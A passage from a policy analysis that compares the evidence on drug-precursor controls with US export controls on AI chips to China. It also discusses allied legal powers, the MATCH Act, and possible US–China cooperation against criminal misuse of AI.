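Giommoni noticed that Cunningham's team dated the Mexican controls differently across studies. Two studies date them from November 2005, when Mexico began cutting imports. A third also uses January 2005, when the government had only decided to tighten controls, and finds a 62 per cent fall from that date. Giommoni found no evidence of deliberate manipulation. But a researcher who can choose among several plausible dates is more likely to find one that coincides with a change in the trend, so he recommends that future researchers register their plans before looking at the data.

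The evidence on Canada's controls is harder to interpret. Canada tightened its rules in January 2003, July 2003 and January 2004. In the United States, methamphetamine purity rose by 16 and 14 percentage points after the first two changes, then fell by 14 points after the third. In Canada, hospital admissions rose by about 20 per cent after each of the last two changes.

Cunningham's co-author Callaghan suggested that large criminal groups had replaced small producers and were making a better product. Giommoni cites other research that found the numbers of sellers, importers and exporters in Canada grew between 1999 and 2009. The first two rules covered the main precursors and the third covered less important chemicals, so the results are almost the reverse of what the theory predicts. A simpler explanation is that the dates of the three rules, all within twelve months, are too close together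 for the method to separate their effects.

These objections do not undermine the American findings from the 1990s. Giommoni considers those findings convincing because Dobkin and Nicosia reached similar results with their own analysis. The finding about Unimed is plausible, and several measures give it some support, but it comes from one research team.

### Fewer laboratories, the same amount of drugs

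Researchers have better ways to test retail limits, because American states introduced them at different times. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, studied 35 states that restricted cold medicines between 2004 and 2006. They compared each state's results before and after its law with changes over the same months elsewhere:

Effect = change in states with a new law − change in states without one

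The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent and production capacity within a state by about 26 per cent. The price did not rise, and neither workplace drug tests nor hospital records showed less use. The DEA had estimated that all but the largest domestic laboratories supplied only 35 per cent of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004, so producers elsewhere could replace the lost output.

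A later study by Freylejer and Orr, which Giommoni and colleagues include in their review, estimated that the limits raised American producers' costs by 114 to 190 per cent. This was the intended effect, but imports from Mexico then grew and prevented 62 to 83 per cent of the price increase that customers would otherwise have faced.

Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2014) compared the state with a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted average of other places that matched its earlier record. Kentucky, Tennessee and the District of Columbia made up almost all of the average. Over two years, police found 1,209 small laboratories in Mississippi, 65 per cent fewer than the 3,500 in the synthetic one. When the researchers repeated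 the comparison as if each of the other places had passed the law instead, none showed as large an effect. Again, they found no change in the price of methamphetamine.

Closing small laboratories also helps prevent fires, burns and pollution. Scott Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that these laboratories cost $29 million in cleanup and $32 million in injuries and deaths nationwide in 2005. The total cost of methamphetamine abuse that year was about $23 billion.

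The Czech Republic had most of Europe's methamphetamine laboratories when it began restricting cold medicines in 2009. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) used a statistical test to find the dates when arrests and poisonings changed, rather than choosing the dates by hand, and found that neither fell. Producers began buying medicines in neighbouring countries, and organised groups with larger laboratories took over part of the market. The arrest records for 2009, the year the restrictions began, were missing, so the researchers had to estimate them. In 2013 the police also made drug markets a priority, which probably raised the number of arrests.

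The most reliable research designs have therefore produced the least encouraging results. One reason is that researchers can evaluate a state law by comparing that state with others, but such a law is easy to get around by importing from elsewhere. A sudden national shortage is more powerful because it affects every state, but it is also harder to evaluate because no unaffected state is left for comparison.

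The burdens of the controls also last longer than the benefits. *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* argues that the controls were probably cost-effective at first, but that producers adapted while buyers of cold medicine still had to follow the rules. Tracking wholesale trade is cheap for the government by comparison. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports that the DEA was spending $20 million a year to track ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, while the campaign to destroy South American coca cost $700 million.

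### Drug supply today

Precursor controls have not kept drugs scarce, whatever they achieved in the past. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that the world produced 3,708 tonnes of cocaine in 2023, roughly four times as much as in the late 1990s. Cocaine in the United States is purer than it was in 2020. Methamphetamine makers who lost access to pseudoephedrine learned to make a potent product from P-2-P, and most of the methamphetamine the DEA now tests is more than 90 per cent pure. In 2026, The Spinoff's *The price of meth has been plunging in NZ* described falling prices in New Zealand, far from Mexico's laboratories.

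These figures rule out a permanent shortage, but they do not prove that the controls have no effect, because production might be even higher without them. Giommoni and colleagues conclude that markets eventually adjust to every intervention, although some effects lasted for years. The most recent intervention they could include dates from 2010, before designer precursors became common.

They also found no study of fentanyl that met their standards. In January 2026, Reuter, Caulkins and others argued in *Science* that a fentanyl shortage had contributed to the recent fall in American overdose deaths, and that Chinese action against precursor suppliers might have caused the shortage. Deaths fell in Canada at about the same time, which suggests a common cause further up the supply chain. The link to precursors is still a hypothesis, but it would fit the pattern of 1995.

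### Why nobody can run the same test on chips

Researchers could build a synthetic Mississippi because dozens of other states had similar drug problems and no prescription law. A synthetic China would require countries that could buy any chip they wanted and had comparable wealth, engineers and technology companies, and no combination of countries comes close to that. The United States is not a suitable comparison either, because chips that Nvidia may not sell in China are available to American buyers, so the control affects both countries.

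A time series does not solve the problem. The controls began in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, which changed demand for AI chips everywhere. Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800 for another year, and many stocked up, so their supply did not suddenly stop in any single month.

The closest thing to a sudden shock came in April 2025, when the US government required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. But in July the government agreed to let sales resume, and by August Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. If Chinese companies bought few H20s later that year, it is hard to tell which government was responsible.

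### What the chip figures can show

Computing capacity is the most direct measure. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to about two million H100s. Epoch AI's catalogue of large AI computers put China's share at 15 per cent and the American share at 75 per cent in March 2025, but it covered only a minority of the world's capacity. Both estimates show that China has far less computing capacity than the United States. They do not show how much China would have had without the controls, since American companies were also spending much more on data centres.

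Statements from buyers are some evidence that the chip controls reduced supply. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In November 2025 Tencent said it would spend less on equipment that year than it had planned, partly because it could not get enough AI chips. In a report published a few weeks later, DeepSeek said its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because it was trained with less computing. Executives may have reasons to blame a shortage, but Tencent clearly had the money to buy more chips.

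Domestic production shows whether China is replacing what it cannot import. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. Each 910C has about 80 per cent of an H100's computing speed, so meeting that target would add the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, almost a quarter of China's total at the end of 2025.

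Some of this apparently domestic production used dies made abroad. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used front companies to obtain more than two million processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan. Each 910C uses two dies, so these could supply up to a million chips. Production figures for 2025 may therefore reflect Huawei's stockpile more than the capacity of Chinese factories.

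Prices are the standard evidence in drug research, but they are harder to interpret for chips, even apart from the mixed evidence on markups and rents in China. Chips, unlike drugs, are not used up, so a company can keep running those it bought before a shortage. The price of new chips can therefore rise sharply while the amount of computing in use hardly changes.

Politicians care most about the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which is also the measure least directly connected to chip exports. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 found that the American lead in a popular ranking based on users' votes had shrunk from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025.

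The small gap between the best American and Chinese models does not establish whether the controls have worked. Chinese developers were behind before October 2022, so the controls may not be the reason a gap remains. They can also narrow the gap without more chips, by improving their algorithms or training on American models' answers. A company short of chips may use most of them to train one excellent model and have few left for experiments or for serving customers, and a ranking of the best models will not show that shortage.

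The rapid growth of computing also makes a large shortage look like a short delay. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If China's capacity would otherwise grow at the same rate, the delay is:

Delay in months = 7 × log₂(capacity without controls ÷ capacity with controls)

A control that halved China's computing power would put it only seven months behind where it would have been, and one that cut it to a quarter would put it 14 months behind. The measured gap between models could therefore mean that the controls greatly reduced chip supply, but it could also mean that they did very little and Chinese companies were behind for other reasons.

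The chip export controls have probably left large Chinese companies with fewer good chips than they wanted. Companies with plenty of money said so, and some of them turned to smugglers, foreign data centres and less convenient domestic chips. Nobody has measured how much this slowed them.

### Few suppliers, and the time it takes to replace them

The largest effects in the drug studies came when governments cut off a major wholesale source. In a passage Shostack quotes in *It’s hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the 1995 shortage to "a highly concentrated input supply market". They warned that such a shortage might be hard to repeat for cocaine and heroin. Making ephedrine or pseudoephedrine takes a large industrial plant, so few factories supply the world. Limits on pharmacy sales don't restrict those factories or their large customers.

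The pattern depends on a handful of cases, and researchers identified it after they knew which interventions had worked. Half of the wholesale controls failed, including a 2005 American rule on mixtures containing acetic anhydride, probably because heroin makers were not using those mixtures. The studies do not measure how strictly officials enforced each rule. A few closures may have worked because investigators had spent years finding the right companies, rather than because there were few companies.

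How long an effect lasted seems to depend on how quickly another source appeared. Methamphetamine makers could change recipes or move to another country, and most measured effects lasted between four months and two years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that cocaine and heroin producers take longer to adapt because they cannot easily move production and have fewer chemical substitutes. The 1989 rules seem to have affected heroin for two to five years. Giommoni and colleagues' longest estimate for cocaine, at least seven years, comes from the disputed rule on sodium permanganate.

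The AI chip industry is even more concentrated than the ephedrine industry, and chip factories take much longer to build than methamphetamine laboratories. By this reasoning, a sudden and complete cutoff should have a large effect that lasts for years. The United States has instead announced its limits in stages, left weaker chips on sale, and for years allowed Chinese companies to rent the chips they could not import.

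A methamphetamine maker has recovered once he produces as much as before, but a Chinese AI company needs more than its old level of computing power to catch up. If it takes a year to regain that level, it will still be behind, because its American competitors will have more than tripled their computing power in the meantime.

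## Why states cooperate on chemicals, and whether they would on AI inputs

No single government could cut off the supply of AI chips. American companies design most of them, but factories in Taiwan make them, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and Dutch and Japanese companies build essential chipmaking equipment. Governments have worked together to control precursor chemicals for more than 30 years, for reasons that apply only partly to AI.

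### What a refused sale costs

About 190 states and the European Union have joined the 1988 Convention. In its annual report for 2025, the INCB (2026) recalls that the two earlier drug treaties called for coordinated and universal action because governments thought it the best way to protect their own citizens. A treaty's preamble is weak evidence of why officials stop a particular shipment, however. A government has a practical reason to refuse a suspicious sale if:

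Harm avoided at home + rewards and avoided penalties from other governments > profit lost

The lost profit is tiny for most chemicals. The 80 tonnes of permanganate that China refused to send to Venezuela in 1999 were worth about $200,000 at the price GMP charged for its small sales in Medellín. All the permanganate that governments stopped in the first phase of Operation Purple was worth about $3 million.

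Refusing a suspicious shipment also earns goodwill, because no government openly wants chemicals to reach illegal drug makers. An importing country that receives a pre-export notification gets free help with its own policing. Most countries both import and export chemicals, so they have reason to return the favour.

Controlling precursors can prevent little harm at home, though, if the drug users live in another country. According to Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026), the US government calls China the largest producer of many precursors for fentanyl and methamphetamine. China has no fentanyl problem comparable to the American one. The Chinese government can ask for something in return for policing its enormous chemical industry, because this costs it money and mostly benefits people in North America.

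### China's cooperation on fentanyl

Chinese controls on fentanyl and its precursors have followed the state of relations with the United States closely:

| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 to May 2019 | Agreed to control all fentanyl-related drugs as a class, and did so | Postponed a tariff increase |
| August 2022 | Suspended bilateral cooperation on drugs | The speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, had just visited Taiwan |
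| November 2023 | Agreed to resume cooperation | Took a Chinese police forensic institute off its export blacklist |
| February to March 2025 | Published a report defending its record | Imposed a fentanyl tariff of 10 per cent, then 20 |
| November 2025 | Required permits to export 13 chemicals to North America | Cut the tariff to 10 per cent |
| February 2026 | No new controls | The Supreme Court struck down the tariff |
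| May 2026 | Added three chemicals after a summit in Beijing | President Trump attended the summit |
| September 2026 | Added two chemicals days before a summit in Washington | President Trump hosted the summit |

China suspended counternarcotics cooperation with the United States in 2022 to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, not over a dispute about drugs. It also broke off talks on climate change and military matters. Its duties under the 1988 Convention stayed in force, but they did not guarantee quick action. The UN listing of three fentanyl precursors took effect in November 2022, but China did not control them at home until September 2024, ten months after it had agreed to resume cooperation.

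Precursor controls and technology controls were already part of one negotiation between the United States and China in late 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists China's promise to halt fentanyl precursors alongside promises to lift export controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chip companies. In return, the United States cut the fentanyl tariff from 10 November, as V. Alexander's *U.S. & China Trade Talks* (2025) explains. It also suspended the BIS rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies.

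In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on Supreme Court IEEPA Decision* (2026), the US trade representative said the tariffs had forced China, Mexico and Canada to curb fentanyl and its precursors. The timing of the November 2025 permits supports this, but China had controlled three precursors before the tariffs existed and added five chemicals to its permit list after the Supreme Court struck the tariffs down. The replacement tariff could not single out one country, according to the United States Studies Centre's *How do the new Section 122 tariffs compare to IEEPA tariffs*, so the administration could not use it to reward China. A better explanation is that China uses drug controls to improve the atmosphere before and after summits, whatever it hopes to gain from a particular meeting.

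Chinese accounts describe the cooperation as a response to American needs. *禁毒合作写入成果共识，中美还可以做更多事* (2026), a commentary from China's state broadcaster (央视新闻), says that many of the joint cases began with an American request and blames the trade on American demand for drugs.

Cooperation of this kind can still produce results. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that American investigators sent China information about two suspects in May 2026. Chinese police linked the suspects to a case they were already working on, and in August they arrested 21 people and seized synthetic cannabinoid precursors that were not on any control list. The American buyers had allegedly made drugs for prisoners across the United States.

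But the two governments' drug intelligence exchange, which dates from 2002, held only its 11th meeting in February 2026, an average of less than one every two years. By contrast, officials use PEN Online every working day, and neither government has to agree to a meeting first.

### When the importing government wants the goods

Unlike precursor controls, chip controls aimed at China cannot rely on the importing government's help. China's customs service has no reason to object to a shipment of H200s that a Chinese company has ordered, except to protect Chinese chip makers. The supplying countries therefore have to enforce the controls themselves, with whatever help they can get from the countries the goods pass through.

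Those countries have weaker motives than Colombia had for stopping permanganate. A server that leaves Johor for Shenzhen does no harm in Malaysia. The Malaysian government cooperates mainly to keep its own access to American chips, and the United States can encourage it with easier licences or threaten it with stricter ones. The threat works only if cooperating helps a country avoid stricter licensing. Malaysia's permit rule did not save it from the US licence requirement, so other governments have less reason to follow its example.

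Suppliers also have far more to lose than chemical exporters. ASML alone could lose up to $9 billion in sales under a proposed American law, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is about 3,000 times the value of the permanganate that governments stopped in 1999, though it is an upper limit because ASML might sell some of the machines elsewhere. An ally that refuses to sell to China may also face Chinese penalties. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned in a 2022 interview that his country would not "just swallow" Dutch restrictions.

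Supplier countries can still use several parts of the chemical model among themselves. They can agree on a list, license exports, and share reports of refused orders and front companies. They can also notify transit countries, whose officials can check whether a local buyer is genuine. None of this requires China's help. But they cannot copy the model's universal membership, because they would be asking China to help restrict its own companies.

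### What allied governments can legally do

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, written in early 2025, compared the powers of the main chip-producing countries with those of the United States and China. In simplified form:

| Power | United States | EU countries | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add goods to a control list without waiting for other countries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
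| Name buyers who need a licence | Yes | Only through sanctions | Yes, for fewer reasons | Yes |
| Control unlisted goods because of their use | Weapons, military uses and advanced chip-making | Weapons and military uses, possibly more | Weapons and military uses | Anything that threatens national security or interests |
| Control goods made abroad | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The first row of the table matters most. The Netherlands used an existing EU regulation to restrict chip-making equipment in 2023, and Japan restricted 23 types of equipment under a 1949 law. So when a government has not matched the American controls, its laws are rarely the only reason. CSIS also cites a shortage of enforcement staff and a lack of willingness.

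Lacking these powers weakens allied controls. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chip-making chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which the rule did not cover. An American-style rule on foreign-made products could have covered chemicals made there with Japanese technology.

American law also bars US citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if the equipment is foreign and not subject to export controls. Allied governments restrict such help only when it relates to weapons of mass destruction, although South Korea and Taiwan use other laws to stop some transfers of chip-making knowledge.

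Some of these gaps have since narrowed. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, to its list of restricted buyers. CSIS had earlier found no ally that publicly restricted Chinese AI or chip companies this way.

If states take too long to coordinate a control, buyers can defeat it by stockpiling before it takes effect. Japan and the Netherlands announced their equipment rules in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September. China imported $5 billion of the equipment that June and July, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Operation Purple did not have this problem because it banned nothing, so honest buyers had little reason to stockpile.

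### Why Wassenaar cannot do the job

Suppliers would probably struggle to agree on a common list through the Wassenaar Arrangement, even though its members already coordinate controls on dual-use goods. Every member has to approve an addition, and Russia is a member. Even before relations with Russia collapsed, adding an item could take up to three years. The founding document also rules out controls "directed against any state or group of states", and US chip controls openly target China.

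Like-minded Wassenaar members have responded by agreeing on controls outside the formal process and writing them into national law, an approach that CSIS calls "Wassenaar minus one". In September 2025 the European Commission did the same for the EU's common list, adding items that Wassenaar's members had failed to adopt. This is faster, but it produces several national lists that can diverge. The arrangement's rules on sharing information about refused export licences also remain tied to a list that no longer includes everything its members control.

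### The MATCH Act

The American Congress is considering a more forceful solution. Members of the House introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the bill would do two things:

- It would write the existing US controls on chip-making equipment into law, so that a future president could not trade them away.
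- It would give allies 150 days to adopt equally strict controls. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to Dutch and Japanese machines that contain American technology.

The dispute is mainly about machines already in China. American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. The machines need constant calibration and new parts, and some experts think they would stop working within a year without their makers' help. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) quotes Brian Mast's claim that China cannot make its own chips without these tools and probably will not be able to for years.

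ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop so quickly. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese, and local companies could hire them. Unauthorised suppliers already sell many parts, and Chinese firms make competitive machines for etching and deposition. Lithography is the exception, and losing ASML's support could set back Chinese chip-making for years. ASML argues that the law would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

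Forcing allies to comply has gone badly before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk argues that a repeat is less likely, because negotiations with the Netherlands and Japan have gone on for years and the sales matter to particular companies rather than to national security. That may be too optimistic, because the harm that controls would prevent in these countries is hard to see, while ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

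Negotiators have already softened the MATCH Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ASML would now need American permission to service restricted machines, instead of being banned from servicing them at all. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, together with the Chip Security Act and a bill that would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. But *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers the MATCH Act too broad, and that Congress may leave it until 2027.

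### Common rules, national rules and the right to develop

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the United States and its partners should set up a shared system that combines limits on training compute, checks on cloud customers and controls on access to finished models. If each country acts alone, companies can exploit the gaps between national rules. Partners hesitate, according to the article, because frequent changes in American policy have made them wary of relying on technology Washington controls.

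The Dutch government wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies may sell to China. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. These positions are compatible with a common list that each government adopts and enforces under its own law, as the 1988 Convention allows for chemicals, but not with a list that Congress writes and gives allies 150 days to adopt.

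Importing countries often have a more basic objection, that export controls keep poorer countries from developing. In 2021 the UN General Assembly voted 78 to 53 for a Chinese resolution against undue restrictions on exports for peaceful uses. China has an obvious interest in this argument. When Congress moved to include the chip bills in the defence package, Beijing attacked them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But countries with no quarrel with Washington, including several EU members, also disliked the national quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule.

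Drug control gives importing countries another reason to be cautious. The treaties are supposed to protect medical supplies as well as prevent trafficking, but wealthy countries still consume most of the world's morphine, even though the INCB says there is enough raw material. Part of the problem may be that some governments' official estimates of their needs are too low. If a chip system asked every country to estimate its lawful needs, a poor country with few experts could submit too low a figure, and suppliers could treat it as a limit. A supplier group that wants wide participation would have to offer something more attractive, such as faster delivery for countries that check their buyers.

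### Rivals with a shared interest in stopping criminals

The incentives change if the aim is to keep dangerous AI capabilities from criminals and small groups. China and the United States both have reason to fear a group that uses AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, and neither loses much by refusing to serve it. A customer who needs 14 B200s for three months is worth about $120,000 to a cloud company, less than the Venezuelan order was worth to the permanganate trade. An importing government could be asked to check a buyer, and it would want to know the result for its own sake.

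Rivals could therefore use most of the chemical model for this purpose, including its common list and its incident reports. Notifications of large chip shipments would not help much, since a small group needs few chips. Rivals would gain more from sharing warnings about stolen model weights, people who rent computing under false names for biological work, and attempts to buy restricted data on dangerous viruses.

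The United States and China took a first step in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, with the next round due by November, and a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House says the two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI.

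The channel looks more like an emergency hotline than like PICS. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) mentions it together with plans to speed up work on military crisis communications. A hotline lets senior officials explain an accident before it becomes a confrontation, but it is not designed to help an investigator find out whether a suspicious customer has told the same story in another country.

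Police cooperation may be a better starting point for that. Besides their working group on drugs, the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security have groups on fugitives, online fraud and violent crimes against children, according to CCTV News. They could add one on criminal uses of AI without negotiating a treaty.

A group of governments sharing warnings about AI would probably achieve less than precursor controls do. A report about stolen model weights reveals a weakness in a company's security, possibly to the government that ordered the theft. Governments also disagree about who is a criminal. Some have used Interpol's wanted notices to pursue political opponents abroad, and they could use AI warnings the same way. Limiting the warnings to a short list of misuses that both sides already treat as serious crimes, such as making biological weapons, would reduce this risk.

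The rivalry over chips would threaten the arrangement too. China suspended drug cooperation over Taiwan and could suspend cooperation on AI crime over the MATCH Act. A permanent multilateral system would be harder to stop with one announcement, although the delay in controlling fentanyl precursors shows it could still slow down.

### Who could run the hub

The INCB is a good model for a neutral hub but could not handle AI inputs itself, because its powers come from the drug treaties. Under article 22 of the 1988 Convention, it can ask a government that neglects precursor controls to explain itself, call for improvements, and finally report the matter to other members and UN bodies. It cannot fine anyone or block a shipment, which is probably one reason governments trust it with their companies' trade data.

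The UN's regular budget pays for the core staff of the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB). The United States and China each contribute about a fifth of that budget, so neither can easily claim that the other controls the board. Voluntary contributions support some of the precursor work. They let interested governments pay for new tools quickly, but a body that depended on them could lose a service whenever a large donor changed its priorities.

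A neutral hub also needs protection from unrelated disputes. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs used to adopt its resolutions by consensus. In 2024 it voted on two of them, and in 2025 members demanded a vote on every one, after disagreements over issues such as cannabis and harm reduction. Listing a chemical has always required a two-thirds majority, so the loss of consensus does not automatically prevent new controls. If new controls on AI inputs required unanimity, as they do under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a single member could block them over an unrelated dispute.

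One organisation could not serve both purposes, because China would not send information about criminals to an office that also helped the United States stop Chinese companies from buying chips. The chip suppliers and transit countries would need their own secretariat, which could admit Taiwan and would not have to claim to be neutral towards China.

The hub for criminal misuse would need both China and Taiwan, so it could not be limited to UN members. It could instead use the membership rule of the World Trade Organization, which admits separate customs territories as well as states and has both China and Taiwan as members. Operation Purple also counted Hong Kong separately from China. As in Purple, two governments could relay the messages until a neutral body was ready to take over. One of the two would have to be a government that both Washington and Beijing trust, and Singapore is a plausible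 candidate.
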